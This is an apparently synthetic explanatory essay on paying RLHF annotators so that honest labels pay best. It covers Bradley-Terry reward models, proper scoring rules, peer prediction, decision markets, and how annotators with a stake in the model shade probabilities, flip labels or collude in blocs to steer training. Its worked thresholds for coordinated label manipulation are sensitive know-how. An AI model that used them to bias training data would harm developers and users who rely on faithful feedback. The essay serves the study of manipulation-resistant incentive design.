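# When annotators care about the trained model more than their pay

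## How do annotators' judgements shape a model, and how can pay reward the truth?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its outputs. The developer pays people, usually called annotators, to read two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is best. The developer then trains the model to give more answers of the kind they chose. Developers of language models adopted the method because people can compare two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tact are hard to put into a rule.

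An annotator's report is what she submits, which may differ from what she believes. Statisticians and economists have designed payments under which an honest report earns the most on average, and these work for people who care only about the money. But an annotator may also care how the trained model will talk about abortion, a war or her own employer, and her report influences that. Whether pay can still keep her honest depends on how labels affect the model's behaviour and on what it means for a label to be honest.

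### From a comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard procedure in three stages. First, the developer takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it to imitate answers that people wrote. Second, annotators compare answers that this model generates, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their comparisons. The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and it can score any answer to any prompt. Third, the developer adjusts the model from the first stage by reinforcement learning so that its answers score higher.

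OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early, well-documented case of annotators' judgements shaping a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking therefore contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. If the contractors had shared the work equally, each would have supplied about a fortieth of the judgements it learned from, a non-negligible share for one person.

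The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that remains the most common choice for reward models according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(annotator prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 0.85 for answer A gives 70%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The developer searches for the scores that make the annotators' labels most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

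One annotator's label can matter a good deal when the annotators are closely divided and the developer optimises hard. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, and the reward model learns from nothing else. If 70 of them choose A, the best-fitting gap between A's reward and B's is ln(70/30), or 0.85. If one of the 70 switches to B, the gap falls to ln(69/31), or 0.80. The effect on the trained model depends on how hard the developer optimises. The usual objective, as Liu and colleagues give it, rewards high scores and subtracts a penalty, weighted by τ, for drifting away from the starting model. The best model under that objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, then with τ = 1 the trained model gives A 70% of the time before the switch and 69% after it. With τ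 = 0.1 the gap counts tenfold, so a single switch that turns a 50–50 split into 51–49 moves the model from giving A half the time to giving it about 60% of the time.

Real reward models also generalise, so a label on one question shifts the scores of answers to related questions, and an annotator can affect answers she never sees. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model's own probabilities to the labels. Liu and colleagues derive DPO from the same objective and the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the annotator's position hardly changes.

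### What counts as a truthful label

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for dishonesty, so a lie affects the fit in the same way as any other label. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives the simplest definition of a truthful label, which is the choice that the annotator's own preferences produced, including the randomness in the Bradley-Terry model. Under this definition, someone who finds two answers nearly equal may honestly pick A today and B tomorrow.

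This standard suits an annotator asked for her own preference, but developers often want something else. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. They may extend the developer's judgement, deciding cases as the developer would if it had the time. They may supply evidence, either about a fact (is this dosage correct?) or about what a community thinks (would most people find this offensive?). Or they may hold some authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions the developer has reason to follow even when it disagrees with them.

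Coyne finds annotators serving as extension, evidence and authority in published work. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened applicants partly by agreement with their own labels, which makes the contractors an extension of the researchers. In an RLHF paper of the same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence. Authority is rarer, and his example is "jury learning", in which the person deploying a classifier chooses which groups decide its verdicts and in what proportions.

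Whether a false label is a lie depends on the annotator's role. An annotator who serves as an extension or as evidence is answering a question, so she lies if she knowingly submits anything other than her best answer. An annotator with authority has a say in the result. If she submits a comparison she doesn't believe because it will move the result her way, she is voting strategically, like someone who supports a small party but votes for a larger one to keep out a third, and few people would call that voter a liar.

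Annotators who compare outputs have many opportunities to vote strategically. Suppose an annotator ranks output A above B and B above C, but fears that B will beat A overall. She can report that C beats B, which lowers B's score and helps A. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this incentive arises because a single reward model fitted to annotators with different preferences behaves like a Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

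It is often unclear which of these roles an annotator has. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they cannot tell from this instruction whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. Payments can reward true answers only after the developer has decided what question annotators are answering.

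Annotators may also have no belief to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially about values. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data flipped the majority verdict on whether an output was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Honest annotators with the same values can also disagree. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) found that people's labels depend on what they think the model can do. Such answers aren't dishonest, but they may be hard to tell from dishonest ones in the data.

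### Paying for truth when someone can check the answer

The simplest arrangement is a fixed price per label. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, paid students by the number of annotations they completed. The pay gap is the expected payment for a truthful report minus the expected payment for the most tempting false one. A fixed price makes this gap zero because true and false labels earn the same amount. Annotators may well be honest anyway, but they have no financial incentive to be.

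The developer can do better when it can later check the answer. Suppose the annotator states a probability q that a factual claim in a model's output is correct, and an expert then looks it up. Paying her in proportion to the probability she gave to the true answer would reward her for exaggerating. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Under this rule, her expected score is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 if she reports those beliefs, but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

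A proper scoring rule is a payment for probability forecasts under which reporting one's true belief maximises expected pay, and it is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Such rules came out of meteorology, and economists now use them to elicit beliefs, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) recounts. The best known is the quadratic score, or Brier score. In a version worth at most 50 cents, the annotator receives $0.50 × (1 − (o − q)²), where o is 1 if the claim proves correct and 0 if it does not. If she believes the claim with probability p, her expected payment is

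$0.50 × [1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²] = $0.50 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²].

Her report q appears only in the last term, a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between q and her belief p and is zero when q = p. An annotator who believes 70% and says so expects 39.5 cents. If she says 100%, she expects 35 cents. Small lies lose her very little, and saying 80% lowers her expected pay by only half a cent. The developer can multiply the whole payment by any positive number, or add a constant, and honest reporting will still maximize her expected pay.

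### Paying for truth when nobody can check it

Most of what annotators judge has no answer that an expert could look up. Peer prediction deals with this case by paying each person according to how their report compares with other people's reports. The founding paper, *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), was written with product reviews and journal referees in mind. The method relies on a person's own impression being evidence of what others will have seen.

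In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is good or bad with equal probability. A buyer of a good product has a good experience 85% of the time, and a buyer of a bad one 45% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a buyer who had a bad experience should still expect the next buyer to have a good one with probability 0.54, because even bad products often give good experiences. If the scheme pays her for matching the next report, she does better to claim a good experience. Miller and colleagues instead turn her report into the forecast of the next report that it implies (0.54 for a good experience if she says "bad", 0.71 if she says "good") and pay her according to a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule, for example, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under that rule, her expected score is −0.69 if she reports honestly and −0.75 if she lies.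 She only has to report what she saw, because the scheme does the calculation.

Peer prediction gives a weaker guarantee than checking answers does. Honesty is an annotator's best choice if the others are honest too, so it is an equilibrium, but there can be other equilibria. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that truth-telling typically isn't the equilibrium that pays most, and they adjust the scoring rule so that it does for yes-or-no signals.

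*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that paying annotators for matching answers, a scheme called output agreement, works if, whatever an annotator privately concludes, she thinks it is also the most likely conclusion for her peer. The buyer with the bad experience does not meet this condition.

### What both methods assume, and a running example

A proper scoring rule pays annotators most for reporting honestly, which makes honesty the best choice only for those who decide by pay. Miller and colleagues explicitly assume that raters maximise expected wealth and get no direct benefit from what they announce. Zhang and colleagues relax part of this assumption with a stricter kind of scheme that also covers people who do not value each extra point equally, such as a worker chasing a bonus threshold, but these people still care only about their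 own score. The RLHF literature does acknowledge other motives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists "ideologically motivated" labellers among the people whose reports a developer may be buying.

An annotator's stake is roughly how much she would pay for the trained model to behave one way rather than another. Her influence is how much her reports change the model, and a convenient measure is the change in the probability that it behaves as she wishes. When both are above zero, a false report can bring her a benefit that the payment rule doesn't account for.

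In the running example, a developer shows annotators pairs of answers to a contested political question and asks which is more accurate and even-handed. Each annotator earns $0.50 if her label matches that of a randomly chosen peer, and nothing otherwise. An honest label matches an honest peer's 70% of the time, so it earns 0.7 × $0.50 = $0.35 on average. A false label matches only when the honest one would not, so it earns 0.3 × $0.50 = $0.15 on average, which is $0.20 less. The concern is an annotator who thinks answer A is fairer, but sees that answer B favors her own political views and wants the model to favor them too.

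The 70% is in line with what developers observe. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and labellers comparing summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) agreed about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The students who worked on *RMB* agreed on 70% of helpfulness judgements and 86% of harmlessness judgements. Those were mostly ordinary quality judgements, and agreement on a political question could easily be lower. At 60% agreement the pay gap shrinks to $0.10, and at 50% it disappears.

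The example also favours the developer by assuming that an annotator expects 70% agreement whichever answer she favours. That would be true if, say, about 82% of the pool favoured one answer and nobody knew which, because two random members would then agree with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or roughly 0.70. But on many political questions people know which side is larger. An annotator who knows that she belongs to a 30% minority can expect to earn $0.15 for the truth and $0.35 for a lie, a pay gap of minus $0.20, even before counting any stake she has in the model. As a remedy, Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a scoring method that rewards answers more common than the respondents collectively predicted, so that honesty pays even for people who think they are in the minority. Coyne's objection is more fundamental. He recommends the authority role for political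 controversies, where agreement between annotators is the wrong measure because representatives of a divided public ought to disagree.

Annotators could also collude. If all of them always chose the answer on the left, each would earn the full $0.50 every time, compared with $0.35 for honest work. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which participants coordinated on uninformative reports in this way.

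## What does a stake in the model do to a payment that rewards truth?

An annotator with a stake in the model gets both the payment for a report and whatever change the report makes to the model's behaviour. The simplest way to combine them is to put a money value on the change and add it to the payment. If the developer asks for a probability, she shades it towards the answer she wants. If the developer asks for a yes-or-no label, she either reports it honestly or flips it.

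### Shading a probability

Take the annotator who states the probability that a factual claim is correct, and let the developer pay her by the same quadratic rule as before, with a maximum of b dollars instead of 50 cents. She believes the claim with probability p and reports q. She would also like the trained model to repeat the claim, true or not, and each unit of q is worth g dollars to her. The number g is her stake multiplied by her influence. If she would pay $10 for the model to repeat the claim, and raising her report from 0 to 1 would make that one percentage point more likely, then g is $0.10. Adding gq to her expected pay gives a total gain of

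b × [1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²] + gq.

As q rises, this expression changes at the rate g − 2b(q − p). The rate is zero, and her gain is greatest, at

q = p + g/(2b).

With g = $0.10 and a true belief of 0.60, she reports 0.70 under the 50-cent rule from the previous example, 0.65 if b is $1, and 0.61 if b is $5. If the formula gives more than 1, as it does when g and b are both $1, she claims to be certain.

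More pay shrinks the distortion but never removes it, because a small enough lie costs her almost nothing in expected pay. With b at $1, each percentage point that she adds to her report is worth 0.1 cents to her through the model. Going from 60% to 61% costs her only 0.01 cents in expected pay. The next point costs 0.03 cents, the fifth 0.09 and the sixth 0.11, so she stops at 65%. Raising b to $5 makes every point cost five times as much, but the first still costs only 0.05 cents, so she still adds it. Her gain from a small lie is proportional to its size and her cost is proportional to the square of its size, so the gain is always larger when the lie is small enough. A developer who can tolerate one percentage point of shading needs b to be 50 times g, and one who can tolerate a tenth of a point needs 500 times g. The same logic holds for other smooth, strictly proper rules. *The Endogeneity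 of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that under these rules a small shift is roughly the slope of the stake divided by the curvature of the score.

The shift g/(2b) does not depend on p, so if every annotator had the same known stake and influence, the developer could subtract the same number from each report. In practice, stakes differ and annotators have little reason to disclose them. Shifts in opposite directions cancel when the developer averages the reports. If 70 annotators shade up by five points and 30 shade down by five, the average is two points too high. A balanced pool removes more of the error than a modest pay rise would, but a pool that leans heavily one way keeps most of it.

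The formula assumes that the stake adds to pay and doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. It therefore describes annotators who want a particular answer regardless of the truth. Many annotators who care about the model presumably want it to be right. For them, a report is most valuable at q = p, so the stake and the payment both favor a truthful report.

The other is risk neutrality, meaning that she values each extra dollar equally. An annotator whose satisfaction rose with the square root of each payment would report about 57.5% when she believed 60%, even with no stake in the model, because moving towards 50% makes her pay less variable. Multiplying the payment by ten would not change this. At 50 cents a question the effect is probably negligible, since someone with other income values the next 50 cents about as much as the last. It matters more if the developer raises b to hundreds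 of dollars to outweigh a large stake.

### Flipping a label

A yes-or-no label allows no small lies. The annotator loses the whole pay gap if she submits the false label and nothing if she doesn't, so she tells the truth exactly when

pay gap > influence × stake.

In the running example the pay gap is $0.20. If switching one label makes the model one percentage point more likely to behave as the annotator wishes, she lies only if her stake exceeds $20. If it raises the likelihood by ten points, as in the earlier case of an evenly divided pool and a developer who optimises hard, a stake above $2 is enough. In a large project her influence would usually be far smaller than either. Her decision depends on the influence she believes she has, so the small effect of one label protects the developer only if the annotators know it is small.

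*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) builds such a margin into payments for online reviews. It requires honesty to pay more than lying by at least a fixed amount, which the designer sets to offset any outside benefit from a false review. In the paper's example, Alice hires a plumber who is good with probability 0.8. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers and bad ones 15%. If Alice is satisfied, she expects the next customer to be satisfied with probability 0.87, and if not, with probability 0.39. The scheme pays $1.54 for a positive review that matches another customer's review and $2.62 for a negative one that matches.

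| Alice's experience | Expected pay for the truth | Expected pay for a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad | $1.60 | $0.60 |

Telling the truth pays Alice $1 more than lying in both cases, so no outside benefit below $1 would make lying worthwhile. The unequal prices save money. If the scheme paid the same amount for either kind of match, a dissatisfied Alice would match with probability 0.61 if she told the truth and 0.39 if she lied, so keeping the $1 gap would take about $4.55 per match. Each honest review would then cost about $3.66 on average instead of $1.40.

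Paying for labels makes everyone with a small enough stake completely honest, which paying for probabilities does not, but only if nobody is close to undecided. The 70% in the running example is an average over many questions, and on some of them an annotator will think that a peer is barely more likely to agree with her than not. If she believes that a peer will choose the honest label with probability x, she expects to earn $0.50 × (2x − 1) more by being honest than by lying. She therefore lies whenever x is below 0.52 if influence × stake is two cents, and whenever x is below 0.70 if it is 20 cents. In general the cut-off is 1/2 + w/(2m), where w is influence × stake and m is the payment for a match. The excess over one half is the benefit of lying divided by twice the payment, as in the probability formula. Raising the payment moves the cut-off towards one half but never all the way,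 so annotators will still lie on a few close calls. Alice avoids the problem only because the example allows her just two experiences, each of which leaves her well away from the cut-off.

Risk aversion distorts an annotator's labels less than her reported probabilities. A label earns her either 50 cents or nothing, and anyone who likes money prefers the label with the better chance of 50 cents. Her attitude to risk affects only how large a stake in the model it takes to outweigh that preference.

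### When part of the pool shares a view

The analysis so far assumes that the other annotators are honest, as peer prediction requires. But an annotator who cares how a model talks about abortion is probably not the only one who does, and several of them may be in the same pool.

Let a share s of the pool always report A, whatever they think of the two answers. Consider an annotator with no stake at all who honestly prefers B. If her peer is honest, the peer agrees with her 70% of the time. If her peer belongs to the bloc, the peer says A. Reporting B therefore matches with probability 0.7(1 − s), and reporting A matches with probability

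0.3(1 − s) + s = 0.3 + 0.7s.

The false label pays more once 0.3 + 0.7s exceeds 0.7 − 0.7s, that is, once s exceeds 0.4/1.4, or about 29%.

| Share always reporting A | Expected pay for B (her honest label) | Expected pay for A | Pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.0 cents | 15.0 cents | 20.0 cents |
| 10% | 31.5 cents | 18.5 cents | 13.0 cents |
| 20% | 28.0 cents | 22.0 cents | 6.0 cents |
| 29% | 25.0 cents | 25.0 cents | 0 |
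| 40% | 21.0 cents | 29.0 cents | −8.0 cents |

Once the bloc's share exceeds 29%, the payment itself rewards the false label, and raising the payment strengthens that incentive. With a 40% bloc, doubling the payment for a match doubles the reward for lying from 8 cents to 16. Each annotator who switches to A increases the loss from honest reporting, until everyone who prefers B has a reason to report A.

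People with weak stakes speed this up. Each percentage point of the pool that always reports A takes 0.7 cents off the pay gap. Someone for whom a false label is worth 10 cents through the model reports truthfully among honest peers, but lies when 14% of the pool always reports A. Someone for whom it is worth 5 cents lies at 21%. A few committed partisans can therefore shrink the pay gap enough that milder ones lie, and those lies then shrink it enough that people who don't care about the model lie too.

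The threshold rises as honest annotators agree more. If their labels match with probability a, it is (2a − 1)/(2a), which is 17% of the pool when a is 60% and 42% when a is 86%, the level of agreement that *RMB* found for harmlessness judgements. Agreement tends to be lowest on contested questions, where blocs are most likely. The calculation assumes the annotator knows roughly how large the bloc is and which answer it backs. If she thinks it equally likely to back A or B, the bloc gives her no reason to switch.

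Probability reports have no such cliff, but a bloc can still move them. Suppose pay falls with the squared distance between an annotator's report and the average of her peers' reports, and a tenth of her peers add ten points to theirs. Her best response is to add one point. If all the honest annotators do the same, the average peer has now added 1.9 points, so each of them should add 1.9, and so on, with their additions rising toward ten. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in payments for reports of how much carbon a field's soil holds. Honest reporting is an equilibrium in its scheme, and a coalition of some of the reporters loses money by shifting its reports, but if all the reporters shift by the same amount, no score changes.

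### Groups that agree in advance

A group that plans together is different from a bloc of people who happen to think alike. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studies how large a group must be before all its members can earn more by lying together, assuming that everyone outside it is honest and everyone cares only about pay.

Their example has 100 workers, each of whom privately sees "high" or "low". A worker sees "high" two thirds of the time. A worker who sees "high" thinks each other worker has a 0.8 probability of having seen it too, and one who sees "low" thinks each other worker has a 0.6 probability of having seen "low". The scheme uses Miller and colleagues' method with a quadratic scoring rule, and pays each worker their average score over comparisons with all the others. If all 100 are honest, each expects to be paid about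 0.63. If 40 of them agree always to say "high", each of the 40 expects about 0.68.

A group member expects only 0.52 from a comparison with an honest worker, about 0.11 less than if everyone were honest. She is sure of 0.92 from a comparison with a fellow member, about 0.29 more than if everyone were honest. She therefore comes out ahead once fellow members make up more than 4/15 of the other workers. Han and colleagues give 27 members as enough in their worked example, but their theorem implies 28. Direct calculation confirms this, since 27 members would each earn 0.625 and 28 would each earn 0.629, against 0.627 for honesty. Changing the quadratic rule to a logarithmic one raises the requirement by one person. Their theorem also shows that if the group is too small to profit by always giving the same answer, no other plan will let all its members profit, such as having some always say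 "high" while others answer at random.

A group that always said "low" would need 81 of the 100 workers. An honest worker is more likely to report "high", so a group that pushes "high" loses little in the comparisons with outsiders, while a group that pushes "low" loses a lot. On a political question, colluding for money therefore favours whichever side people already expect to win, and a minority bloc would have to be motivated by its stake in the model.

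These thresholds assume that members commit to the plan before they see their own signals and then keep to it. A member who sees "low" may regret the agreement. In the group of 40, she expects 0.48 from saying "high" as promised, compared with 0.52 if everyone had been honest. Under Han and colleagues' stricter standard, a plan succeeds only if no member expects to do worse than under universal honesty, whichever signal she receives. This raises the minimum group size from 28 to 45.

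In the running example, where A and B are equally likely to be the honest label, members of a group that always reports A earn more than they would if everyone were honest only when the group exceeds 40% of the pool. Between 29% and 40%, they all earn less than they would if everyone were honest, but no member gains by leaving alone and no outsider gains by staying honest. The plan works quite well for people who want the model to favour A, even though it is a poor way to make money.

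A stake has more effect when annotators act together, because they can count their joint influence. Suppose ten of the 100 annotators agree always to report A. They would have reported A half the time anyway, so the plan flips about five labels per question and costs each member about 8 cents in lost pay. If each flipped label moves the model by one percentage point, the plan moves it by five, and a stake of about $1.55 covers the cost. Acting alone, each would have needed a stake of $20. But the agreement is fragile. A member who sees that B is better can gain about 14 cents by reporting B, and this reduces the group's effect by only one point, which is worth 1.5 cents to her. Ten friends who trust one another might keep to the agreement, but ten strangers on a labelling platform probably wouldn't unless they could see one another's labels.

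### How far a better payment rule can help

The 29% figure applies to one simple rule, which pays for any match with a single peer. Jurca and Faltings instead compare each report with several others and pay most when all but one of them agree with it. Even good plumbers disappoint some customers, so unanimous praise is a little suspicious, and paying less for it removes the reward for everyone saying the same thing. Jurca and Faltings then look for payments that make honesty each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders report, assuming everyone outside the group is honest. In simulations of 5,000 randomly generated settings, this protection cost almost nothing while colluders made up less than a third of the pool, but the cost rose steeply beyond that. They also prove that no payment can provide this protection when colluders are more than half the pool, because the colluders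 have enough reports to offset anything the honest annotators say.

*Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) studies people who submit trained classifiers rather than labels. It uses a rule called correlated agreement, which pays for agreement on the same question and deducts for agreement between answers to different questions. Here too, honesty remains the best choice while fewer than half of the participants manipulate, provided that the honest participants' classifiers are as accurate as possible. The limit falls as those classifiers become less accurate.

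In the running example, the deduction can cancel out a bloc entirely. An annotator who imitates people who always say A gains from agreement on the shared question and loses the same amount from agreement across questions. This works only if the developer knows what the bloc has in common and records labels accordingly, in this case by political side. If it instead records them by position, as "left answer" and "right answer", and shuffles the order, a partisan's labels look unrelated from one question to the next, the deduction no longer cancels the gain, and the threshold returns to 29%.

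Checking some labels against known answers avoids the problem, because the comparison no longer involves other annotators. Suppose the developer checks one question in five and pays $2.50 when the label matches an expert's. If an honest label matches 70% of the time and the opposite label 30%, honesty earns an extra 0.2 × $2.50 × 0.4 = $0.20 per question on average, however many people say A. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, for a broad class of schemes, adding peer prediction means the developer must check more often than with checks alone. With peer prediction, the checks must be frequent enough to draw an annotator away from the most attractive arrangement in which everyone ignores the question. With checks alone, they only have to make honesty worthwhile for each annotator individually. Checks do require questions that an expert can settle,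 though, and which of two answers on abortion is more even-handed may not be one.

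## What goes wrong when a report also decides which outcome is observed?

A developer with no expert to consult can release the model and pay annotators according to how users receive its answers. Suppose it asks an annotator how likely users are to find each of two answers helpful, trains the model to give the answer with the higher forecast, and scores her forecasts against users' ratings. Users rate only the answer the model gives them, so her report determines which of her two forecasts the developer can check. She may therefore be able to raise her pay by lying, even if she doesn't care how the model behaves. Economists and computer scientists found this problem in markets used to advise decisions.

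### Markets that forecast the results of a decision

In his 1996 essay *Policy Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that people bet on the consequences of a choice before anyone makes it. In one market they bet on whether the United States will go to war during the next presidential term, and the organisers cancel all bets if Bill Clinton loses the election. In a second market they bet on the same question, but the bets are cancelled if he wins. Each price estimates the chance of war under one election result, and the gap between the prices estimates how much the election matters for war. Hanson later called these "decision markets". A company could open one for each of its options, take the option with the best price and refund everyone who traded in the others.

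A question that has no right answer can gain one when it is asked separately for each option. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid forecast. If the government imposes social distancing when the forecast is for many cases and does nothing when it is for few, either forecast will be wrong, because distancing keeps cases low and without it they rise. A pair of forecasts, few cases with distancing and many without, can be right whatever the government does.

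Prices can mislead even when traders are honest. Hanson gives an example in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* ("futarchy" is his word for government by decision markets). Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the other market. If they reveal the truth about B before they choose, they will flip B only when it always lands heads, so a contract that pays $1 for heads on B is worth almost $1 to anyone who buys it earlier. When Bolton Bailey ran the experiment, bidders priced B far above A. A developer that privately tests answers before release would create the same bias, because an annotator asked how users will like an answer *if it is released* can assume that it passed. Hanson proposes leaving no time for news between the price and the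 decision, letting insiders trade, or making some decisions at random.

### Why an expert with no stake can gain by lying

Good timing does nothing about a problem that Hanson's proposal left open. Suppose a company must choose between actions A and B, and its only adviser believes that A would succeed with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1. The company will take the action with the higher forecast and pay her the quadratic score −(o − q)² dollars, where q is her forecast for that action and o is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. (A fixed fee on top would make the payments positive.)

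If she reports 0.5 and 0.1, the company takes A. Her forecast misses by a half whatever happens, and she earns −0.25. If she reports 0 for A and 0.1 for B, the company takes B, and she expects

−(0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = −0.09.

The annotator prefers B because its failure is easy to predict. Her false report on A costs her nothing because the company never tries A. She gains 16 cents, and the company takes B, which is a fifth as likely to succeed as A.

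She can also report A honestly and exaggerate B. If she thinks A's chance is 0.4 rather than 0.5, she expects −0.24 from reporting both honestly. If she instead claims 0.41 for B, the company takes B and she expects about −0.19, although her forecast for B is 31 percentage points too high. One failure of B would be little evidence that she exaggerated, since her inflated forecast still gave failure a 59% chance.

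Othman and Sandholm noticed in 2010 that an adviser could gain by steering the choice in this way. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) recounts their proof that no payment can make complete honesty her uniquely best report if the company chooses without any randomness. If two advisers agree about A but disagree about B, they expect the same pay for any given report that leads the company to take A for certain. The payment therefore gives neither of them a reason to be accurate about B.

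Chen and colleagues show that the same thing happens in a market where traders forecast one after another and each earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. A company is choosing between solar and wind power, and the current prices imply a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but puts solar at one third. If she corrects only the solar price, the company invests in wind, where she has improved nothing, and she earns zero. If she corrects the solar price and also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and she expects to earn 2/9. The market pays her for correcting the solar price only if the company invests in solar, which she believes is the worse investment.

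### Taking every action some of the time

Chen and colleagues show how to restore honesty. The company must give every action some chance of being taken, which they call a decision rule with full support, and divide the score by that chance. If R(a) is the probability of taking action a, and S(a) is the adviser's expected score on it under an ordinary proper scoring rule, her expected pay is

Σ R(a) × S(a)/R(a) = Σ S(a).

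The probabilities cancel, so she expects the same pay as if the company tried every action and scored every forecast. She therefore gains nothing by changing which action it takes. They compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions he rarely marks unless those questions count for more when he does mark them.

Suppose the company takes the action with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time, and divides the adviser's score by the probability of the action it took. In the first example, the honest adviser now expects −0.25 − 0.09 = −0.34. If she reports 0 for A, she expects −0.50 − 0.09 = −0.59. Both the randomness and the division are necessary. If the company randomised but paid the undivided score, she would expect about −0.25 for the truth and −0.09 for the lie, almost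 the same as without randomising.

Chen and colleagues prove that every payment that works in a market, whatever the market's final price, has this general form. The company can choose the probabilities after reading the forecasts, as long as it gives every action a nonzero probability and the experts know that it will.

If the company randomises, with a 1% chance of taking B instead of A, it gives up 0.01 × 0.4, or four successes in every thousand decisions. The payments may be a bigger problem. Suppose it uses the 50-cent quadratic rule and divides by 0.01 when it takes B. An adviser who forecast 0.1 for B receives $49.50 if B fails and $9.50 if it succeeds, but 99 times in 100 she receives nothing for that forecast. If her forecast is right, her average payment for it is 45.5 cents, with a standard deviation of about $4.70. If the company cuts the chance to 0.1%, it loses a tenth as many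 successes, but the largest payment rises to $500. If it instead caps every payment at 50 cents and keeps the 1% chance, the incentive for each forecast is worth at most half a cent.

Payments of this size also make risk aversion matter, which it hardly does at 50 cents a question. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. A quadratic rule pays her 93.75 for an honest forecast if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails. If her satisfaction rises with the square root of the payment, she does best by reporting about 69%. A payment of either zero or nearly $50 gives her more reason for caution than this rule does.

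### Paying for the result

Some companies won't take an action they believe to be worse just to test a forecast. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies a company that asks an expert which action to take and how well it will turn out, always follows the advice, and pays according to the outcome. A plain quadratic score can again reward a bad recommendation. Suppose the best action leads to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action leads to one bad outcome for certain. In the paper's version of the rule, an honest forecast of the best action earns 0.1 on average and an honest forecast of the bad one earns 1, so the expert recommends the bad action.

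Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the only payments that avoid this give or sell the expert shares in the company's project. Each share pays, say, a dollar for each unit of value the company obtains. The company can sell the shares at rising prices, as long as the prices are the same for every action she might recommend. Once she holds any shares, she wants the company to take the best action. She keeps buying until the next share would cost more than she thinks it is worth, so the number she buys shows how much value she expects from her recommendation.

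In the first example, suppose a share pays $1 if the chosen action succeeds. The company sells fractions of a share at a price that starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching 50 cents when the annotator holds one share and $1 when she holds two. If she recommends A, she thinks a share is worth 50 cents, so she buys one for a total of 25 cents and expects a profit of 25 cents. If she recommends B, she buys a fifth of a share and expects a profit of only one cent, so she recommends A.

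Her payment under this scheme, for a forecast q, is 2qo − q². This equals

o − (o − q)²,

which is the quadratic score that failed earlier plus a dollar for success. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that adding a proper scoring rule to a payment based on the decision maker's own result elicits an honest forecast as well as good advice, provided the scoring rule has a suitable scale. The scale matters because a large reward for accuracy would make predictable failures attractive again. If the company tripled the quadratic part and left the dollar alone, an honest expert would expect −0.25 from A and −0.17 from B, and would recommend B. With two possible outcomes, the payment is safe as long as the quadratic part counts for no more than the dollar does.

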